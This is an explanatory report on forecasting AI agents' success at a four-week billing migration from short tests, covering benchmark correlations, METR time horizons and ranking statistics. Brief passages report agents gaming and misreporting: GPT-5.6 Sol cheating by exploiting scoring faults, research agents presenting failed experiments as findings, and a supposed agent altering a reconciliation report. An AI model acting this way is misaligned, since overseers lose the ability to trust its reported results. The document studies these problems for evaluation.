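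Its results are still sensitive to details of the method. Without random redrawing of the target tasks, the rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified drops from 0.67 to 0.39. Song and colleagues also tuned several settings using held-out validation. If they used the same held-out models for tuning and for the reported results, those results somewhat overstate how well the method predicts.

The selected questions are poor content evidence. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 63 of the 100 questions selected to predict it come from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web-page images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the models can already do the basic coding questions. This supports Murphy's argument that irrelevant tests can predict well. It also casts doubt on Song and colleagues' claim that the selection reveals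 which skills a benchmark requires.

### Tests of persistence and adaptability

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed that long tasks depend on "precursor" abilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and built simple computer-generated tests of each. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests correlated above 0.8. A test that takes about ten steps also correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds of steps.

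Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars. When a study has few models, predictions can have wide errors even if the correlation is high. Suppose that SWE-bench scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. At a correlation of 0.95, the 95% prediction interval for a new model of average strength is about ±25 points with five models in the study and ±16 points with ten. The abstract does not give the number of models, and Brown and colleagues call for testing more of them. They also singled out the 0.95 correlation from several tests, and the highest of several correlations tends to be an overestimate.

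Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) found that tests of supposed components of scheming (pursuing hidden goals by deception) poorly predicted the results of fuller tests that Apollo built later.

### An earlier forecast and what followed

A forecast made before the results exist is a stricter check, because nobody can adjust it to fit them. In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how the best agents would do in January 2026. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Their method has two steps:

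Elo = *c* × release date + *d*

score = σ(*e* × Elo + *f*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

In the formula for σ, e is the mathematical constant. The S-shaped curve keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1.

To choose among six forecasting methods, the researchers fitted each one to older AI models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six question-and-answer benchmarks. The method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 points. Some of these trial forecasts covered only two months, so they offered little evidence about how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

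For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues predicted 54% for agents in a simple scaffold and 87% for agents in the best available ones. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the 87% forecast and well within the method's usual error. Scaffolds affect scores too much for this result to test the 54% forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

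They also predicted scores of 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts. They warned that models trained to reason at length before answering might exceed all these forecasts.

A forecast like this is about the best agent anyone will have built by a certain date, so the billing company can't use it to judge a particular agent. But it suggests that votes on chat answers contain a lot of information about agents' scores, even though they have no obvious connection with repairing software.

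### What a correlation over 14 models proves

The margin of error for a correlation depends on the number of agents. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* agents. For *r* = 0.80 and 14 models, *z* is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.30. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.93. PACE's 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified has an interval from about 0.22 to 0.89. With 50 models, the interval for 0.80 would shrink to between 0.67 and 0.88.

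These intervals are approximate for rank correlations and probably too narrow here, because the formula treats the models as independent. The 14 models in PACE come from eight developers and include three Claude models, two GPT models and two versions of Kimi. When Song and colleagues left out one Claude model, the other two stayed in the data. A harder test would leave out all the models from one developer at a time.

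The correlation also depends on how widely the agents differ. In a group ranging from a small free model to the best on the market, differences in general ability are enough to make almost any two tests correlate. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models from ten developers between SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Since tests of such different skills correlate this strongly, a correlation of 0.80 for tests chosen to predict an agent benchmark is less impressive than it sounds. Amin also found that the slope of the relationship differed fivefold between developers, so a regression fitted to one developer's models could badly mispredict another's.

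If the company keeps only the strongest agents, the correlation is likely to fall. Psychologists call this range restriction. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, and the test scores of the remaining agents have a standard deviation *u* times as large as before, the correlation becomes

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

A correlation of 0.80 falls to 0.55 when the spread of the agents' scores is halved and to 0.32 when it is quartered. The typical prediction error in points doesn't change, which is another reason to report it. An error of four points is small if the agents range from 20% to 80%, but it makes the forecast nearly useless for choosing between two agents at 70% and 72%.

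### Separating a skill from general strength

A latent factor model is a way to describe this general strength. It treats each test score as the sum of a hidden ability and an error:

score on test *j* = *a*ⱼ × ability + error

where *a*ⱼ, the loading, expresses how strongly the test depends on the ability. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72 even if they had nothing in common besides the general ability.

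Kearns found that the hidden abilities in factor models are often proxies for a language model's size. Factor models leave size out because psychologists developed them for people, who have nothing like the scaling laws by which larger language models do better.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats an AI model's size as one influence on several hidden abilities. Those abilities, together with measurement error, affect the test scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better, relative to its complexity, than ordinary factor models did. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws. But developers often don't publish the size of their leading models, so a company would need a substitute, such as a general capability index.

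With such an index, the company can collect discriminant evidence. Suppose that its test of persistence correlates at 0.80 with success on two-day migrations, and that the general index correlates at 0.90 with the persistence test and 0.85 with the migrations. The partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains among agents of equal general strength, is

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.15

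In this example, the persistence test adds almost no information beyond the general index. It may still be a quick way to rank a varied group of agents, but the company shouldn't claim that persistence explains the migration results. With a dozen agents, the partial correlation would also have a very wide interval.

Another approach describes tasks by several demands instead of one general factor. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes ADeLe, which rates each task on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention and reasoning it needs and how unusual it is. Researchers can use a model's results on many rated tasks to profile its abilities, then compare that profile with the demands of a new task. To use ADeLe for the billing migration, someone would have to rate the demands of four weeks' work, including any that appear only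 because the work is long.

### How long the criteria are

The tasks whose results these studies try to predict are far shorter than the billing migration. A SWE-bench task is a single bug report, and Pimpale and colleagues cut off each run at 50 messages. A test that predicts SWE-bench scores therefore predicts results on another fairly short test.

Short tests can be checked against longer tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks in which an agent takes one codebase through 5 to 15 dependent steps, building on its own earlier code. It also mentions benchmarks with tasks of up to 20 hours. If those 20 hours are hours of human work, they are still only an eighth of the migration's 160 working hours.

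Longer tasks can be difficult to use as a check on short tests. The agents in *Multi-step SWE* often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. If most agents score near zero, there is little difference between them for a short test to predict. The benchmark also covers only nine models, so a correlation of 0.80 between short-test and long-task scores would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.96.

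*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaves more room to distinguish between agents. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 48.1% of the 77 command-line tasks, and 16.8% of scored runs across all 15 models passed. The billing company could run its short tests on the same 15 models and compare the results, although success at varied command-line tasks is still quite different from success at a database migration.

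### Comparing groups of known ability

When testers have no results from long tasks to compare with a short test, they can check whether the test separates people already known to differ in the skill, which is called known-groups evidence. Lu and colleagues collected it for GAUGE, their benchmark of financial modelling, by giving its tasks to 12 senior analysts, 18 junior analysts and 25 finance students. Each person built models for three companies and was scored the same way as agents.

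The seniors averaged 88.3 out of 100, the juniors 66.0 and the students 43.2. The lowest senior score, 83.8, was above the highest junior score, 76.6. This is strong evidence that GAUGE scores reflect something that comes with professional experience. It doesn't show that the test can distinguish between two experienced analysts, or that it predicts how well someone will do on a valuation that takes weeks.

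Claude Fable 5 scored 53.4, the highest of the 24 agents that Lu and colleagues tested. It scored above the average student but below 15 of the 18 juniors. Agents had 30 minutes, while the people had no such limit and typically took three and a half to four and a half hours per model. The agents' shortfall may be partly due to their time limit.

The same score can also mean different things for a person and an agent. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that tests that work for people can rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may rely on memorisation or shortcuts. In GAUGE, only 10% of Fable's models had a serious structural fault, such as a balance sheet that didn't balance, compared with 17% of the seniors' completed models and 55% of the juniors'. Fable also passed a larger share of the judgment criteria than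 the juniors did, but its overall score was lower, perhaps partly because GAUGE gives more credit for excellent work than for a bare pass. An employer would still be wrong to treat Fable as a slightly weak junior analyst, because its strengths and faults are different.

Judgment was the main weakness of most agents. Every agent passed more of the mechanical criteria than of the judgment criteria, with a median gap of 26 points, while the seniors' gap was less than four points. If the billing company's short tests cover mostly mechanical work, an agent could score well on them and still make poor decisions about when to switch over.

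### Six days of research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a criterion much closer in length to the migration. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent, which had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

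The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also spent less than half of their model budget, even though none of their own reviews, over dozens of rounds, recommended acceptance. When a review criticised the study's design, they mostly added caveats instead of changing it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and got a similar result.

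A short engineering test would have correctly predicted that these agents could write the code and run the experiments. They failed at judging when the work was good enough, when to start again and how to use the remaining time. A one-hour test with a stated goal and an automatic score requires little of this judgment. The billing migration is less open-ended than research, but the agent would face the same kind of decision if its table design turned out to be wrong in week three.

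The study's graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two failures are also weak evidence about the agent's success rate, since an agent that succeeded at half of such projects would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. And because nearly all the evidence comes from one agent, the study can't show whether agents that score better on short tests also do better research.

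### How well tests predict people's work

Correlations in personnel selection look low next to those in these agent studies. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered the older estimates that OPM reproduces. The estimate for work samples fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and the estimate for general cognitive ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

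The revision concerns how researchers correct for range restriction. Employers usually know the job performance only of people they hired, whose test scores tend to be closer together than those of all applicants. This tends to lower the correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had made large adjustments even for studies that tested existing employees, where the narrowing was probably small. Some specialists defend the older adjustments, so the revised figures are not settled.

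If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.33 means that the better-scoring of two random applicants will do the job better about 61% of the time. PACE put 84% of pairs of models in the right order, but this doesn't mean that tests of agents are better than tests of people, because the 14 models may differ more in general strength than applicants for one job do. PACE also predicted an automatic score on a benchmark, whereas studies of employees often rely on supervisors' ratings of months of work. If the billing company used short tests to predict how satisfied its finance department would be a year after a migration, the correlations might be much closer to those for people.

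Tests can also predict early work better than later work. In *Degradation of Validity Over Time* (2001), Keil and Cortina found that correlations between ability tests and performance tend to fall as people spend longer on a task or in a job. But in *Personality Scale Validities Increase Throughout Medical School* (2009), Lievens, Ones and Dilchert found that conscientiousness predicted students' grades better in later years than at the start.

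These trends may not apply to agents, which may not learn and change on the job as people do. But the demands of a migration also change, from writing scripts in the first week to reconciling, testing and deciding in the last. The company can check for such a change in its two-day migrations by comparing the test scores with each day's results separately. If the scores predict the first day much better than the second, the overall correlation is a poor guide to how well they will predict the fourth week.

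## Extrapolating to tasks longer than any tested

Two-day migrations are about the longest tasks the billing company can run repeatedly, so it has to extrapolate from two days to four weeks. The best-known tool for this is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They compare very different tasks by the time a skilled human needs for each, and measure how an agent's success rate falls as that time increases.

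### How METR estimates a time horizon

The original study went as follows:

1. Collect tasks of many lengths. The suite had 170. Sixty-six took people only seconds, such as choosing which file probably contains a password. Another 97 took from a minute to 30 hours, including one of about an hour that required converting data from one format to another. The other seven were the eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench.
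2. Time skilled humans. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length.
3. Run each agent about eight times on every task, and count each run as a pass or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the agent's success rates against the logarithm of human time.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

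The curve is

p = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the S-shaped function that Pimpale and colleagues also used. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

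p/(1 − p) = (*h*/*t*)^β

Suppose that an agent gets these results:

| Human working time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Odds of success | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds of success by three, so β is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79. The 50% horizon is four hours. An 80% success rate corresponds to odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours/4^(1/β), or about 42 minutes. Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so the fitted *h* and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

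The four hours are human working time, not the agent's running time, which depends on its speed and budget. METR, which tracks the estimates on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

Only connected work counts towards a task's length. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Many agents could split up parts of the billing migration, such as comparing balances customer by customer, so the migration may be somewhat shorter on this scale than its 160 working hours.

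### The 50% and 80% horizons of one agent

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes (interval 27 to 170 minutes). The 80% horizon is more relevant to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it, although the model is still expected to fail one in five tasks of that length.

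The 50% and 80% horizons can also give different impressions of progress. GPT-5.2 had a 50% horizon of about 5.9 hours, half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon of 66 minutes was almost the same as that of Opus 4.6.

The curve can cause part of such a difference. It has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. Suppose the agent in the worked example improves from 25% to 50% on the 16-hour tasks and stays the same on all the others. With equal numbers of runs at each length, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises from 4 hours to about 9, but the 80% horizon falls from 42 minutes to 36, even though the agent did no worse at any length.

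Higher success rates are even harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers would need it to complete about 300 independent tasks of similar length without failing. If 2% of those tasks were broken, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

### Longer tasks and later agents

People use time horizons for two kinds of extrapolation. One predicts an agent's performance on long tasks by extending its success curve beyond the shorter tasks it was tested on. The other predicts the performance of future agents by extending the growth of the time horizon over the years. The billing company needs the first kind, but most published forecasts are of the second.

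Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. If that rate continued, an agent with a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, would appear around mid-2029. The 80% interval for that date is about two years wide, but it doesn't account for future changes in the trend or differences between the tests and real work, which Kwa and colleagues regard as the larger uncertainties.

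An error in an agent's measured horizon matters less for forecasts about future agents than for forecasts about that agent today. In one example, a horizon of 39 minutes is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away from one month. If the true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. A forecast about future agents therefore depends mainly on the growth rate and can tolerate large errors in any single horizon.

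*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this contrast by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could make the doubling time wrong too.

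The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 160-hour one would take just over a year at the faster rate and more than two years at the slower one. An agent with a 160-hour horizon would still fail at half of the tasks of that length.

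### Whether human time measures difficulty

Both extrapolations assume that the time a human needs for a task captures most of what makes it hard for an agent. This assumption holds fairly well on average. In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in success rates.

The fitted curve predicts an agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length much better than it predicts success on any particular task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at some length can therefore be an average of tasks the agent almost always completes and tasks it almost always fails. Similarly, an agent with a predicted 20% success rate on four-week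 tasks might complete a particular company's four-week migration nearly every time, or it might never complete it.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to replace the straight-line relation between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose almost steadily with log human time. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

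The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real software jobs from METR's own work and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The agents attempted it about 30 times and failed every time.

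If the four-week estimate for the billing migration comes from an engineer who knows the old system well, the migration's length on METR's scale could be well over 160 hours. The ratio of a newcomer's time to that engineer's is probably smaller for a long project than for a short one, because the newcomer learns the system once and then works faster. But METR compared only jobs that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, so its data don't show how much smaller.

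Some changes even make a task harder for people and easier for an agent. METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names and removed the name of the report to search from the instructions. The time people took rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. With the original instructions, o1 had often searched for the name it was given, which didn't quite match the one in the files, and then guessed.

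For each test, the company could record the cost of the labour, the value of the result, and how much help the agent needed from a person, as well as the human time. If agents succeed less often on vague two-hour tasks than on clear ones, human time alone is not a sufficient measure of difficulty, and a suite of mostly clear tasks overestimates the horizon for real work.

The combined cost of human and AI labour is a promising feature, because professionals now rarely work without AI tools and it is becoming difficult to time them without any. It also accounts for work that several people share. However, AI labour keeps getting cheaper, so a task's cost in 2026 can't be compared directly with its cost in 2028. Adding features also makes results harder to interpret, because most people have a rough idea of what two weeks of work involves but not of what a list of eight ratings means. Estimating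 the effect of each feature also takes more long tasks than anyone has.

### The curve beyond the data

Several curves can fit the same results but give different success rates for longer tasks. The 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.59 in the logistic formula. A Weibull curve, the more flexible form of the half-life model, can pass through the same two points with a κ of about 0.49.

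At four hours of human time, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 66% and the Weibull curve 67%. Telling them apart there would take many thousands of runs. At 160 hours, the logistic curve gives 18% and the Weibull curve 9%. The choice of curve hardly matters within the tested range, but using the Weibull curve instead of the logistic halves the forecast for the migration.

Neither curve accounts for problems that appear only after days of work, such as a work record too long for the model to process at once. If success drops sharply at that point, both forecasts are too high. They could also be too low, because the model may recover from its mistakes.

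### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. These include whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the environment changes while the agent works, whether the agent must coordinate with others in real time, and whether it has no easy way to check its answer. A task gets one point for each factor that applies.

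Raters scored the tasks on factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, though the way the raters chose the factors may exaggerate this effect.

The billing migration has many of these factors. Wrong invoices can't be unsent, customers keep buying while the two systems run side by side, and some errors surface only at the year-end audit. If it scored 10, the straight-line estimate would put its success rate 55 percentage points below that of an average task of the same length. An 18% success rate can't fall by 55 points, so the estimate can't be accurate that far from the data, but it does suggest that 18% is too high.

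Messiness had less effect on the trend. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the cleaner halves of these tasks. This supports the forecast that agents will keep improving at somewhat messy work, but the suite had no very messy tasks to test it on.

METR also repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the time estimates. METR timed contractors on four repairs that reviewers had estimated at less than 15 minutes, and the repairs took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If the easy tasks take longer than their labels, the analysis underestimates the early models' horizons and overestimates the growth rate. The check also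 provides little evidence about long tasks, because only three SWE-bench Verified tasks have an estimate above four hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on real research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Different task lengths may explain some of this gap, but it is large enough that a single time horizon for all research work would poorly predict success on either kind of task.

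In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that such data refute the long horizons in popular charts. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasters had extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, from METR's earlier results.

This comparison overstates the error in METR's measurements. The longer figures are extrapolated from a general capability index, and METR never measured those horizons. The human times also differ, because METR's contractors are newer to the work than a company's researchers. Naam allows up to a factor of ten for this, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. Messier work is a likely reason for the remaining gap. For the billing company, its own two-day migrations are therefore better evidence than a published horizon for some other kind of work.

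### How little evidence there is at the long end

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. By then, METR (2026) had moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the original intervals.

The larger suite has 228 tasks, but only five take a person 16 hours or more. Of the 31 that take at least eight hours, only five have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

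Five tasks provide very little information. If an agent can solve three of five, the 95% interval for the share of all such tasks it can solve runs from 15% to 95%. Running the same five tasks again would not narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR counts only successful attempts, and on many of the longer tasks fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The people who gave up might have needed much longer, so the recorded lengths are probably too short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

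Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gives the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task in a suite, evaluators can tell that it exceeds the suite's range but not by how much.

Cheating, in which an agent exploits a fault in the scoring, makes these estimates even less stable. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

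In the worked example, suppose the agent passes 25% of its 16-hour runs honestly and another 25% by cheating. The horizon is four hours if the cheating runs count as failures and about nine hours if they count as successes, even though the results on all the shorter tasks are the same. For an agent whose horizon is already near the length of the suite's longest task, a similar change in scoring can move the horizon far beyond that length.

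The billing company should count cheating as failure in its forecast, because an agent that alters the reconciliation report has not reconciled the accounts. But the agent may still have been able to do the work honestly, so the lowest of the three figures isn't necessarily the best estimate of its skill.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but results on judgment were weaker. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

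Longer tasks extend the range over which agents can be observed. But the times humans would take on these tasks are estimates, and errors in those estimates would still shift the horizon. The weak results on judgment also make it harder to apply a horizon measured on automatically scored tasks to work such as deciding whether to roll back a migration.

### From a horizon to a forecast for the migration

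Within the range of task lengths tested, the method measures how agents performed on tasks they attempted, and another tester could repeat the runs. The company can use the result to compare agents that differ widely, or to estimate success on clear, self-contained software tasks of a few hours. The 160-hour figure is a forecast because no runs were made at that length, and the company should state its assumptions with it.

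Changing one assumption at a time for Claude Opus 4.6 gives these forecasts:

| Assumption | Success at the migration |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve, 50% horizon of 12 hours | 18% |
| Weibull curve through the same two horizons | 9% |
| Logistic curve, horizon at the low end of its interval (5.3 hours) | 12% |
| Logistic curve, horizon at the high end (60.6 hours) | 36% |
| Logistic curve, migration equivalent to 800 hours for a newcomer | 8% |

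The third and fourth rows keep the slope of the curve fixed, although it would probably change with the horizon. No row allows for messiness. Combining assumptions would widen the range.

The company can test the extrapolation on a smaller scale by fitting the curve only to tests of up to four hours and predicting the results of its two-day migrations, which take an engineer about 16 hours. If the curve predicts 25% and the agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, these migrations are much harder for it than expected from their length, and the forecast for the full four-week migration should be lower than the curve's prediction. If the prediction is accurate, the curve has held over a fourfold increase in length, but going from two days to four weeks is a further tenfold increase.

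## Ranking agents by short tests

The forecasts for the billing migration range from 8% to 36%, so they give the company little help in deciding whether to use an agent. If it has already decided to use one under supervision, choosing which agent is easier, because the short tests only have to rank the agents in the same order as the migration would.

The company can rank agents by test score without knowing the shape of the curve that connects scores with success, as long as the chance of success rises with the score throughout the range in which it compares agents. Suppose ten agents take the tests. The tests correctly rank the five weakest agents in order below the five strongest, but they rank the five strongest in the reverse of their order on the migration. The tests still order 35 of the 45 pairs correctly, and the rank correlation is 0.76, but a company that picks the top scorer gets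 the fifth-best agent. This could happen if the strongest agents earn their last few points by skipping checks that a one-hour test doesn't reward.

### Ranks and pass marks

The *Uniform Guidelines*, the US rules on hiring tests, require separate support for ranking. Under section 14(C)(9), which Corada's *Technical standards for content validity studies* reproduces, an employer with a test based on content evidence may rank the people who score above a minimum only if it shows, by a job analysis or otherwise, that a higher score is likely to result in better job performance. A test's resemblance to the job is not enough to justify ranking. For example, repairing conversion scripts is part of the migration, but an agent that repairs nineteen out of twenty may be no better at the whole job than one that repairs seventeen and reports the other three as unsafe to run.

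A pass mark is the main alternative to a ranking. In section 5(G) of the guidelines, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agencies that issued them warn that evidence good enough for a pass mark may not be good enough for ranking. They were concerned about rankings that have a greater adverse impact on some groups of applicants than a pass mark would, but the warning makes sense for agents too, because a ranking acts on every difference in score, however small, and not just on whether each agent passed.

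One difficulty with a pass mark is deciding where to set it. Section 5(H) recommends a level consistent with the proficiency employers normally expect of their workforce. The billing company could give the tests to its own engineers and use their results as a guide.

The company can also combine the two methods by first rejecting any agent that falls below the pass mark on an activity essential to the migration, such as deciding when to roll back, and then ranking the rest. Otherwise, an agent could rank high on its total score despite a failure that would ruin the job.

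### Whether a lead is real

Suppose that agent A passes 62 of 100 tests and agent B passes 58. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.069

or about seven percentage points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −10 to 18 points, so the result is compatible with a clear lead for either agent.

The company can do better if both agents took the same 100 tests, because some tests are hard for everyone and their difficulty then affects both scores. It should count the tests on which the agents differed:

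| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 52 | 10 |
| A fails | 6 | 32 |

The agents had the same result on 84 tests, which contribute nothing to the gap. With *b* tests that only A passed, *c* that only B passed and *n* tests in all, the standard error is

√([(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*)

Here the standard error is 4.0 points, and the interval for A's lead shrinks to between −4 and 12 points, which is still too wide to call A better. If the agents were equally good, the 16 tests on which their results differed would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 6 about 45% of the time. At these rates, a four-point gap would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 380 paired tests. If the results were independent, it would take about 1,150 tests for each agent.

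Comparing many agents also inflates the top score, because the company picks it for being high. The effect grows with the number of agents. If ten agents each have a 60% chance of passing any of 100 tests, the top one will score about 67.5% on average and lead the runner-up by about 2.6 points, but the company should expect it to score 60% on new tests. Ten agents also make 45 pairs, so a significance test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about two pairs as different even if all ten agents are equal.

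The remedy is to split the testing into two rounds. The company uses the first round to pick a few leading agents and the second to compare them on new tests. It reports only the second set of scores as evidence of which agent leads and by how much.

### Bands of agents

The company can group agents that the tests can't separate into a band and treat them as tied. If the standard error of each difference is 4.0 points, two scores would have to differ by 1.96 × 4.0, or about eight points, for the agents to count as different. If four agents score 70%, 64%, 60% and 58%, the top band reaches down to 62% and includes the first two. The company can then choose between them on price, speed or how easily its engineers can follow their work.

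Fixed bands can separate agents whose scores are too close to distinguish. For example, the agent at 64% is in the top band and the one at 60% is not. No choice of bands avoids this, because agent A can be too close to B to distinguish, and B too close to C, while A is clearly better than C. It is more accurate, though less tidy, to list for each agent the others that the tests can't distinguish from it.

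Agents share a band only because the evidence is too weak to rank them. They could still perform quite differently on the migration, and more tests would narrow the band.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

A ranking from short tests holds on longer work if the same agents rank in a similar order on long tasks. The usual measures of how closely the two orders agree are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau.

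Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the agents' positions in the two orders. If there are no ties, *n* agents, and a difference *d* between each agent's two positions, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Kendall's tau compares the agents two at a time. Without ties, *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, of which *C* are in the same order in both rankings and *D* are in opposite orders. Tau is

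τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

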